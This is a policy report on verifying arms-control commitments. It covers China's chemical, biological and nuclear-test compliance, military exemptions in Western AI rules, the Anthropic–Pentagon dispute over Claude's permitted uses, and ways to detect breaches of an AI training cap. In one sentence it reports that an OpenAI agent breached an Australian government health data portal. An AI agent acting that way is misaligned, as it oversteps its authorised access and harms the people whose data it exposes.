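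The best evidence that China's international commitments can apply to a PLA laboratory is probably the Institute of Chemical Defence in Beijing, which belongs to the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets each member keep one small facility that makes Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medicine or protection, with a limit of one tonne. China's is at the institute, so the army has to report how much nerve agent it makes to the OPCW and let inspectors check. OPCW staff made a technical visit there in June 2019. China also reports one Schedule 1 inspection in 2022, which probably took place at the same facility.

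The inspectors look only at the declared facility and its chemicals, not at the rest of the institute. They would need a challenge inspection to see a laboratory that China hadn't declared.

#### The weapons Japan left behind

In 1945 retreating Japanese troops buried or dumped chemical shells across China. China says they have been found at more than 120 places in 18 provinces and regions. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires Japan to destroy them and China to cooperate.

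Japan should have finished destroying the chemical weapons it abandoned in China by 2007, and China counts four missed deadlines up to 2022. By the end of March 2023, the two countries had destroyed 65,903 items, and 32,300 more were in storage. Japan has estimated that 300,000 to 400,000 are buried at Haerbaling, in the northeast. Between January 2018 and January 2023, crews there dug up 29,358 and destroyed 12,705, so the backlog of recovered items grew.

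China blames Japan's "insufficient attention and inputs" for delays in clearing the chemical weapons Japanese forces abandoned in China. In April 2026 a Foreign Ministry spokesman again pressed Japan to move faster, according to CGTN's *China urges Japan to speed up addressing abandoned chemical weapons* (2026). This is China's account, though Japan did agree to the deadlines it missed. Old mustard gas shells are also slow and dangerous to dig up, and the pandemic stopped work for a time. The delay isn't evidence of a Chinese breach, but it gives Beijing its own reason to value the OPCW, whose inspectors record how little Japan has done.

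#### Drugs as weapons

The American complaint is about chemicals that knock people out, such as fentanyl, an extremely strong painkiller. In 2002 Russian special forces pumped a fentanyl derivative into a Moscow theater to end a hostage crisis, and more than 120 hostages died.

The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024) notes that scientists at a Chinese military research institute have expressed interest in military uses of drugs like fentanyl. Other Chinese organizations have done military research on animal venoms and marine toxins. The department writes that it "cannot certify" that China has met its obligations, a phrase it has used since 2021. It certifies that Burma, Iran, Russia and Syria are in non-compliance. The department's charge against China is based on suspicious interest in these substances,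 and its public report doesn't claim that China has made a weapon.

At talks in November 2023, China replied that it doesn't use fentanyl for law enforcement. This was only a partial answer, because the Americans had raised the possible development of an aerosol. China also opposed a 2021 decision by the convention's members that spraying such drugs isn't a legitimate police method. With Iran, Russia and Syria, it argued that the convention permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement and lets each member choose its own methods.

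This dispute falls largely outside the inspection system. Fentanyl isn't on the treaty's schedules, so nobody has to declare a laboratory that studies it. The United States could ask for a challenge inspection of the military institute, but the State Department calls such a request an "escalatory step" and prefers to try diplomacy first. It may also doubt that inspectors would find anything illegal, since expressing an interest in fentanyl doesn't break the treaty.

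### Nuclear tests: a treaty that isn't in force

China carried out 45 nuclear tests between 1964 and 1996. It set off the last one on 29 July 1996, announced a moratorium, and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) that September. The treaty bans every nuclear explosion. China had wanted an exception for peaceful explosions but gave it up during the negotiations.

China has signed but never ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Neither has the United States ratified it, since its Senate voted it down in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty can't take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine have not. China is therefore bound by its own moratorium on nuclear testing and by a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026) marked the moratorium's thirtieth anniversary by praising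 its "restraint, reliability, and responsibility".

The treaty's monitoring organization, the CTBTO, already has 307 of its 337 planned facilities operating (CTBTO 2026). They detect shock waves in the ground, sea and air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The network can identify explosions equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and it detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. But the CTBTO cannot send inspectors to search a suspicious site until the treaty is in force, and even then an inspection would need the votes of 30 of the 51 members of its executive council.

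#### Lop Nur

China's military runs the country's nuclear test site at Lop Nur, in Xinjiang. *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* (Kimball 2020) describes an April 2020 State Department report that raised concerns about extensive digging there, the use of chambers for containing explosions, and signs that China might be preparing to operate the site all year. China responded that it remained committed to the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. The department also accused China of blocking data from monitoring stations on its territory, according to The Washington Times (2020). The CTBTO, which runs the monitoring network, said at the time that data from China's stations had flowed without interruption since August 2019, after a gap that began in 2018.

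Digging at a test site doesn't show that a country has tested a bomb. All the nuclear powers keep their old sites in some degree of readiness, and the test-ban treaty allows experiments that use plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. But China has more to gain from testing than the United States, which carried out more than 1,000 tests and has far more data for the supercomputer simulations that replaced them.

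The accusation became much more specific on 6 February 2026, the day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted a "yield producing nuclear test" on 22 June 2020. *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026) quotes him as saying that China had also prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said the Chinese military had hidden its tests because it knew they broke its commitments. He said it had used "decoupling", which means setting off the bomb in a large underground chamber so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock.

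Eleven days later his colleague Christopher Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan, 720 kilometers from Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event. He said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*. In Geneva on 23 February he more cautiously called it "a probable explosion", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). He added that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States allows near its own site in Nevada.

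The CTBTO did not confirm the claim. On 6 February its head, Robert Floyd, said that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test on the day in question, and that later analysis had not changed this (CTBTO 2026). On 17 February he added that the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. Both were equivalent to far less than 500 tonnes of TNT, and their cause could not be determined with confidence from the data. The coordinates he gave are about 60 kilometers apart, though location estimates for such weak events can be badly off. Yeaw spoke of only one explosion, so the second event would still need an explanation.

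#### How big was it?

A rough calculation shows why the argument is hard to settle. For explosions set off tight against hard rock, seismologists often use the formula

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons).

A magnitude of 2.75 gives a yield of about 5.4 tonnes of TNT, which is tiny for a nuclear test. But an American experiment in a salt cavern in 1966 showed that decoupling, or setting off a blast in a large cavity, can make the blast look about 70 times smaller on seismometers. The Lop Nur event could therefore have been a test of about 380 tonnes. In hard rock the reduction is probably smaller, perhaps 40 times, which would give about 220 tonnes. The formula for converting magnitude to yield is also less reliable for events this small.

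DiNanno's "hundreds of tons" is physically possible if China dug a suitable chamber and used it, but the US government has published no evidence that it did. Without the chamber, the same signal is consistent with a few tonnes of ordinary explosives. Seismic waves alone can't distinguish a chemical blast from a nuclear one. The United States set off an underground chemical explosion on 30 September 2026 to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

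Independent seismologists have been cautious about the U.S. allegation that China conducted a secret nuclear test in 2020. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, found that the ratios between types of wave looked like those of an explosion, but he noted that the signal was weak. That account comes from a news blog, *U.S. Discloses Fresh Seismic Evidence Alleging China's Secret 2020 Nuclear Test* (2026), so it also deserves some caution. According to a press report carried by Jewish World Review, other experts expected that seismic data would probably be inconclusive even when combined with satellite images. *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*, a paper by Rombach and Wirth for a German policy institute, also treats the charge as unconfirmed.

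China's ambassador in Geneva, Shen Jian, first responded on 6 February by complaining about American "false narratives" without addressing the alleged test, according to Japan Today's *U.S. accuses China of secret nuclear testing* (2026). By 23 February he was calling the accusation "completely unfounded" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. That motive is plausible, since Trump had called in 2025 for American tests "on an equal basis" and DiNanno suggested that Chinese testing was part of the reason. Washington also wanted to bring China into a new nuclear treaty.

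The claim could be true even if it was politically motivated. A former senior official told CNN that the government had declassified the information about the 2020 test, so American officials may already have known more than they said in their public reports. The report covering 2024 mentioned only continuing concern about China's moratorium. The public evidence suggests that an explosion is more likely than an earthquake, but probably nobody outside the US and Chinese governments can tell whether it was nuclear.

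### Compliance, evasion or uncertainty?

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's commitment | Member since 1984 | Member since 1997 | Signed in 1996, not ratified; moratorium since 1996 |
| Checks | Annual reports, no inspections | Declarations and routine inspections; challenge inspections possible but never used | Sensors worldwide; inspections only once the treaty is in force |
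| Military bodies it reaches | Military medical institutes | Institute of Chemical Defence and any other PLA laboratory | The test site at Lop Nur |
| Main US charge | Undeclared past program; military toxin research | Military interest in fentanyl-like drugs and toxins | One secret test in June 2020 |
| US confidence | Firm about the past, "concern" about the present | "Cannot certify" compliance | Stated as fact, then as "a probable explosion" |
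| China's answer | It has always complied and wants a verification mechanism | It doesn't use fentanyl for policing | "Completely unfounded" |
| What the public record supports | A probable past breach, little certainty about today | Compliance at declared sites, doubt about research elsewhere | No large tests since 1996, uncertainty about very small ones |

China seems to have kept the parts of its arms-control commitments that foreigners can check. Nobody disputes that it stopped large nuclear tests in 1996, and the American report on chemical weapons contains no complaint about China's declared plants. The allegations concern small explosions, undeclared research and an old program that no inspector ever had the right to look for. One explanation is that good checks make China comply. Another is that China behaves much the same whether or not anyone can check, and accusations survive only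 where nobody can disprove them.

Both are probably partly true. But governments accept strict checks most readily on weapons they no longer want. China agreed to chemical inspections when nerve gas was of little use to an army with nuclear missiles, and it stopped nuclear testing only after finishing a series of tests for newer warheads. Its record on these treaties may therefore overstate how well it would keep to a limit on something the PLA badly wants, as it seems to want AI.

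The biological weapons case is the most worrying for anyone relying on an unverified promise. If the State Department is right about the dates, China kept an offensive program for several years after promising to have none, and its annual reports omitted the program for decades. The Soviet Union did the same on a far larger scale. Its annual reports didn't expose the program either, and the world learned the details mainly from defectors.

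All three texts cover the armed forces. They bind "each State Party" and exempt no agency, so the PLA had no military exemption to rely on, whereas the scholars' draft AI law would give it one. The texts' exceptions depend on the purpose of an activity. A military doctor may study toxins for protection, and the police may use some chemicals for law enforcement. Most current disputes are about these exceptions. American officials suspect that China's "protective" research isn't protective, and China defended a broad reading of "law enforcement" that would let its police decide for themselves which drugs to spray.

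The State Council then issued matching regulations on controlled chemicals in 1995, two years before ratification, and the industry ministry gained an office to collect the declarations. Since the 2019 visit to the Institute of Chemical Defence took place, someone in the military chain of command must also have told the institute to count its nerve agents and allow the visit, though that order isn't public.

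## Do American and European AI rules bind their own armies and spies?

The European Union's AI law exempts armies and intelligence services, unlike the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, which have no such exemption. In the United States, most limits on military AI are ones the government set for itself and can change. A Chinese negotiator can therefore respond to an American proposal to restrain AI by asking whether the Pentagon would accept it too.

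### The European exemptions

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI, regulates "high-risk" ones and puts extra duties on companies that train very large models. Article 2(3) leaves the member states' powers over national security untouched. It also excludes AI systems to the extent that they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers private contractors as well as ministries.

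ECNL (2022), a European group that works on civil-society law, complained that an earlier draft didn't make clear whether a company would have to comply if it built a product on its own initiative to sell only to armies. Under the final wording it wouldn't.

Because of the words "exclusively" and "in so far", the Act can cover one use of an AI system and exempt another. Suppose a French company sells software that finds people and vehicles in video. If the Lyon police use it to search street-camera recordings for a suspect's face, it is a high-risk system. Once the duties for high-risk systems take effect, the company will have to manage the software's risks and design it so that people can oversee it. If the French army uses the same software to find tanks in drone footage, the Act does not apply to that use. If the army then lends its copy to the Lyon police for a football tournament, the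 Act applies for as long as the police use it.

Terrorism is the difficult case, because the police treat it as a matter of public security and the intelligence services as one of national security. A legal critique, Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, points to this unclear boundary and to a conflict with EU case law. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that governments can't escape EU law just by citing national security when they make phone companies hand over customers' data.

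A company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market has duties that grow once the computation used to train it passes 10²⁵ operations. Selling the model to an army as well doesn't remove those duties, but they presumably wouldn't apply to a model trained only for an army.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 members that is separate from the EU, has its own AI treaty. The Council of Europe (2024) opened the convention for signature in Vilnius, and the United States was among the first to sign. The European Commission (2025) describes three carve-outs:

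- Activities related to national security are excluded, on the understanding that they still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions.
- Research on systems that nobody can use yet is excluded, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- National defense is outside the convention altogether, because the Council's founding statute keeps it out of such matters.

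Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the convention's national security clause a "blanket exemption". That is slightly too strong, since the clause sets a condition, but the convention gives nobody much power to enforce it. ECNL (2023) argued during the negotiations that no such exemption was needed. Older human rights treaties already let states restrict rights for national security, as long as the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate.

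Older human rights treaties still apply to European spies. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception had violated the right to privacy, and the court could hear a future case about an AI system that sorts intercepted communications.

### What applies to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies

The United States has no general AI law. The White House's April 2025 rules on how federal agencies use AI do not cover national security systems.

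The best-known military rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Three senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt from the review, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against missiles. The directive doesn't cover cyber tools.

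The original 2012 version covered drones that lose their radio link, the case on which the CMC has published nothing. If communications failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned aircraft was allowed to attack only targets an operator had already selected.

President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, signed in October 2024, went further and covered the intelligence agencies. An accompanying framework banned some uses of AI, such as removing people from decisions to use nuclear weapons, and required testing and human oversight for "high-impact" uses. Agency heads could waive some of the requirements.

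How much of this is still in force is unclear. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the memorandum and ordered a review of everything done under it, but that did not by itself cancel the memorandum. The nuclear rule has the firmest basis, because Congress passed a defense act for fiscal year 2025 that sets a policy of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. Other limits have probably weakened. In a January 2026 memorandum, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

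Congress can withhold money, hold hearings and demand reports. It has required the Pentagon to tell the defense committees about changes to Directive 3000.09 and to report every year on the autonomous weapons it approves, though the public may never see those reports. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, can obtain secret documents and must report to Congress. But Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. A judge later found the firings unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors general.

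Lawmakers have been slower to write binding limits. A 2023 bill would have barred federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but it didn't pass. *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, an article on the little-known news site The Vanguard USA, mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon. The duty would fall on companies, so it might not cover an accident with software that the Pentagon wrote itself.

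### State laws and the White House accord

California's frontier AI law, in effect since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest must publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state. New York has passed a similar law. These laws could affect a company that sells models to the Pentagon, but a state can't regulate the federal government's own operations, so they wouldn't bind a military laboratory in California. The California law also lets companies redact what they publish to protect national security.

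The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, has even less to do with government use of AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor.

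All of the duties quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) fall on companies. One is to ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways", which would not cover the National Security Agency deliberately using a model to break into a foreign network.

The controls might still catch some flaws in a model before the Pentagon gets it, but after that the company may see very little. Anthropic, for example, couldn't read the Pentagon's prompts to its Claude models, or even the risk scores that a built-in safeguard recorded.

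### A supplier tries to limit its military customer

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national security customers, in March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but refused to lift the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

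The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest account of the dispute in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to be used in combat without human supervision, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

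Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the Pentagon had no interest in the prohibited uses: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that work without human involvement. The Pentagon objected to a company deciding which uses to allow. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter the model in the middle of a war. He also said that Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time to ask for exceptions, which no commander would welcome during an attack.

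Why did the Pentagon insist, if it didn't want those uses? The word "lawful" matters because no American statute bans autonomous weapons, and the main limit on them is a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite. Anthropic wanted a limit that the secretary couldn't change by himself. The Pentagon answered that elected governments should set such limits. That is a serious argument, but it depends on somebody in government setting them.

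On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use emergency production powers to compel it to provide its services, two threats that were hard to reconcile. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation.

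Two federal courts then reached different results under two different laws.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defense procurement statute about adversaries who sabotage or subvert a system | A broader 2018 law that also covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product |
| Could Anthropic interfere? | It couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it | It shapes each new version in training, and the Pentagon needs new versions |
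| Motive | The government retaliated against a critic | The government acted on the refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

The appeals judges wrote that they did not dispute the California result under its narrower definition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law required deception, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticized the California judge for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created by a supplier reserving control over lawful military uses.

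On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work. Neither court was asked to decide whether the Pentagon may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing.

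The contract failed to bind the Pentagon. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break. Similarly, in 2018 Google let a contract for analysing drone footage lapse after its employees protested, and other companies carried on with the work.

The terms still had some force. The Pentagon could have signed them and quietly ignored them, since Anthropic would not have known. It fought them publicly instead, perhaps because its lawyers took the contract seriously. The six-month phase-out also suggests that the American military depends on commercial models much as the PLA seems to, so a training cap on American companies would slow the Pentagon too.

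### The comparison with China

| | China | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written exemption | Military clauses in the network and data laws and in the scholars' draft AI law | White House rules on agencies' AI leave out national security systems | AI Act excludes military and national security uses |
| Published internal rules | Nothing on when a machine may fire | Directive 3000.09 and the 2024 framework; many other rules are secret | Varies, since each country governs its own forces |
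| Outsiders able to expose a breach | Foreign researchers and occasional leaks | Courts, press, Congress, inspectors general | Courts, press, parliaments |

On paper, China isn't the most permissive of the three. The scholars' draft would cover the Ministry of State Security (MSS), while the AI Act doesn't apply to a French intelligence service's national security work. Western governments also want the kind of military clauses that an American official might criticize in China's rules.

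Published rules are a clearer difference. The Pentagon's directive may be weak, but anyone can read it and judge how weak it is. A foreign government can compare it with a new weapon and ask about any apparent conflict.

The American and Chinese systems differ most in how well outsiders can expose a breach. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents showing that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Two years later an appeals court found that the program went beyond what Congress had authorized, and Congress ended it. After the i-Soon leak, by contrast, Beijing extended its secrecy rules. Snowden's case also shows the limits of American oversight, because the program had run in secret for years and the director of national intelligence had given Congress a false answer about it.

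Anthropic's lawsuit put private emails, draft contract language and Michael's four-page memorandum on the public record without a leak. The record includes a message Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally declared the company a security risk, saying "we are very close here" on a contract. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) also briefed lawmakers publicly on the dispute. A Chinese company in Anthropic's position could not bring a comparable suit, because Chinese courts can't hear lawsuits over acts of defense.

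Most of what became public, however, was about the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Tech Policy Press' *A Timeline of the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute* cites press reports that the military was using Claude in the war against Iran, but the public record doesn't show what Claude did there.

### Beijing's argument

China complains that Washington asks others to accept limits it won't accept itself, and there is good evidence for this. The United States didn't sign the A Coruña declaration on military AI, and its September accord puts no limits on the government. A Chinese military spokesman criticized the American use of AI in Venezuela and Iran in March 2026, days after the Pentagon blacklisted a supplier for refusing to allow lethal autonomous warfare. If Washington proposed a cap on training for companies in both countries but exempted its own military, Beijing could fairly exempt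 its military too.

The usual reply is that the American and Chinese exemptions may be equal, but Beijing could more easily learn of an American violation than Washington could of a Chinese one. American reporters, lawmakers, litigants or disgruntled engineers might reveal that the Pentagon had broken a promise to China, whereas no one inside China could safely publish that the PLA had broken the same promise.

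This is a fair answer to the charge that the two systems are equally opaque, but not to the charge of double standards, because the press can't expose breaches of limits that Washington hasn't accepted. American transparency is also less secure than this answer assumes. Trump has removed watchdogs, and suppliers who saw what happened to Anthropic may keep future disagreements private.

The difference could make an agreement harder for the United States to sign, because American officials would expect their own violations to become public while they would have to search for China's with satellites and spies.

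## How could outsiders tell whether a commitment was kept?

American officials would need to know what a Chinese violation looks like from outside before looking for one with satellites or spies, and that varies a lot between the commitments under discussion. The table starts with the breach that outsiders are most likely to notice.

| Commitment | A breach | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|
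| Reporting AI incidents | A PLA or MSS tool does damage and Beijing keeps quiet | The damage, if it happened abroad |
| A cap on large training runs | A military data center trains a model past the limit | The building and its power supply, but not what the chips are computing |
| Limits on AI in weapons | A drone attacks a target that nobody approved | The drone, but not its software |
| Human control of nuclear decisions | Officers launch on a program's say-so | Almost nothing before a war |

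Victims can expose an incident without the culprit's help. Australia, for example, announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, VOA reported. But victims may not learn who owned the agent, and if it damaged only Chinese networks, foreigners might never hear of the incident.

Rules for weapons are much harder to check than rules for data centers, because an army may have to capture an enemy drone and read its software to learn how much the drone decides alone. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) rated how well governments could verify several kinds of agreement. They thought governments could check rules on data centers within five years if they worked seriously at it. They rated verification for AI-enabled weapons "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same five years.

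Commitments about nuclear command would be even harder to verify. An officer at a launch desk looks the same whether he has checked a warning or is repeating what the software told him. A foreign government would need an informant or an intercepted conversation to tell the difference.

### Satellites and electricity

Large data centers are hard to hide from satellites. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, commercial images with a resolution of 50 centimeters or better show features such as the main halls, electrical substations, rows of backup generators and cooling equipment. Governments have sharper images, but a think tank can buy usable ones for roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer.

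Images can show that an official announcement is wrong. In April 2025 the developer of a data center in the United Arab Emirates announced that its steel structures were complete, but a picture taken 18 days earlier showed that workers hadn't finished the foundations. Images are less useful for finding a site nobody has announced, or for following what happens indoors once construction ends. The Federation of American Scientists also concentrated on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and an army could do a lot with a smaller site.

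Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that outsiders can detect computing sites down to about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd beside a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

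The 10-megawatt limit depends largely on one experiment, in which a program that searched satellite images found every data center above that size and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better, but they assumed at first that nobody was trying to hide anything. If a government is trying to hide data centers, they think outsiders can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

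Electricity records could help, because AI chips in constant use draw nearly the same power at three in the morning as at noon. China's grid companies are state-owned, so a foreign government would have to persuade Beijing to share the records or steal them. Wasil, Reed and colleagues point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that a government could also put a data center inside a power plant, where its consumption would be hard to pick out.

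### Would 20,000 chips stand out?

The PLA institute in the earlier examples wanted 20,000 chips. A rough calculation with illustrative numbers shows what a satellite analyst could say about them.

xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis has about 200,000 chips and a published capacity of about 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts a chip, including cooling and everything else on the site. At that rate, 20,000 chips need about 30 megawatts, or 40 if they are newer chips that draw 2 kilowatts each.

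Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to start missing data centers below 10 megawatts. At 30 megawatts, the building would probably be recognizable to an analyst as a data center, but it wouldn't look unusual among the others. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. That estimate probably left out some in China, and the worldwide total must be much higher now.

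The analyst could then count the cooling units to estimate the power. When Epoch AI did this for Colossus, it estimated 200 to 500 megawatts. With the same relative error, the estimate for the PLA site would be 20 to 50 megawatts, enough for about 13,000 to 33,000 chips. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, the site could reach a cap of 10²⁶ operations in 35 to 87 days.

So Washington would know that the site could break the cap within three months, but not whether it had. The institute could also spread its chips over 20 buildings, with 1,000 chips in each. Each building would then draw only about 1.5 megawatts, so satellites would probably miss most of them. Training one model across scattered sites is now harder than training it at a single site, but Harack and colleagues assumed, to be cautious, that it will soon be almost as efficient.

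### Chip sales, tenders and journals

Outsiders could also find chips by tracing them from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think more work could trace many of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for. The institute's 20,000 chips would be 2 percent of that remainder.

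Exporting countries could watch their customs records for surges in chip sales. Those records would not include smuggled chips or chips that Chinese factories make for Chinese buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten consider new chips easier to track than old ones because so few companies make the essential parts. But tracking Chinese-made chips would require inspectors or cameras in Chinese factories. Tracking would also begin only when the agreement did, and the PLA could keep any chips it had already bought.

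The procurement studies relied on tenders and journals, which are the easiest evidence to gather and for others to check, because anyone who reads Chinese can look at them. These sources leave out classified work.

Foreign researchers are losing access to Chinese sources. In 2023 CNKI, China's main database of academic papers, cut many foreign subscribers off from its collections of theses, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Some Chinese government websites don't open for visitors from abroad, and Beijing tightened its secrecy rules for government contracts after the i-Soon leak. If Xi announced a cap and PLA requests for AI chips disappeared from public websites a month later, foreign researchers couldn't tell whether the army had stopped buying chips or stopped posting the requests.

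### Spies, defectors and whistleblowers

People inside a program are the only source on this list that can report what a model is for. They could reveal a breach of any of the four commitments, including the one on nuclear command. Foreign intelligence agencies could recruit them, and an international body could offer them rewards and protection. Wasil and colleagues mention an American program that pays people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties.

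A bonus is unlikely to persuade many PLA engineers to inform, because Chinese law allows the death penalty for serious espionage. An informant would mostly need a way out of the country for himself and his family. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think whistleblower programs would be fairly simple to start, but their success depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are. But an army can choose loyal people and keep the group small.

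AI may also change this kind of work. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that agencies will need human sources more because AI will flood the world with false information and may weaken the security of electronic messages. It also warns that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign officers will operate, and China has many cameras that could help with this.

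Evidence from spies is also hard to use. If an informant in Wuxi told the CIA about a secret training run, Washington could confront Beijing privately, but publishing the details might get him killed. Other governments would have to take the Americans' word for it, as they have been asked to do over the alleged nuclear test at Lop Nur. Electronic spying has the same drawback, and it also needs investment. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, still recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing without another country's cooperation.

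### Inspectors and chips that keep records

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. An international agency could run inspections, or the two countries could inspect each other.

Inspectors can count chips, look at cables and interview staff. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists ways a host could fool them, such as keeping chips in a secret room or moving them during the visit. To catch this, inspectors could compare the building with its design and search whatever leaves it. But even a complete count of the chips wouldn't show what they had been used to compute.

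Researchers therefore want the equipment to keep records. There are two main approaches:

- **Inside the chip.** Some AI chips already have security features that can prove which program they are running without revealing the data. Harack and colleagues think it would take several years to design new features of this kind and for the new chips to make up a meaningful share of the total.
- **Outside the chip.** Inspectors could attach devices to the network cables or power supply and compare the traffic or electricity use with what the operator declared. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build some of these within months, and Baker and colleagues add that operators could fit some versions to existing chips.

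A technique called a cryptographic commitment could keep the records secret. While the institute trains its model, a device turns the program and data into a short string of characters, like a fingerprint, and gives only the string to the inspectors. Later the institute feeds the real program and data into a sealed computer that both countries have checked. Without showing the inspectors the data, the computer confirms that the program and data match the string, counts the operations, and reports whether the run stayed under the cap.

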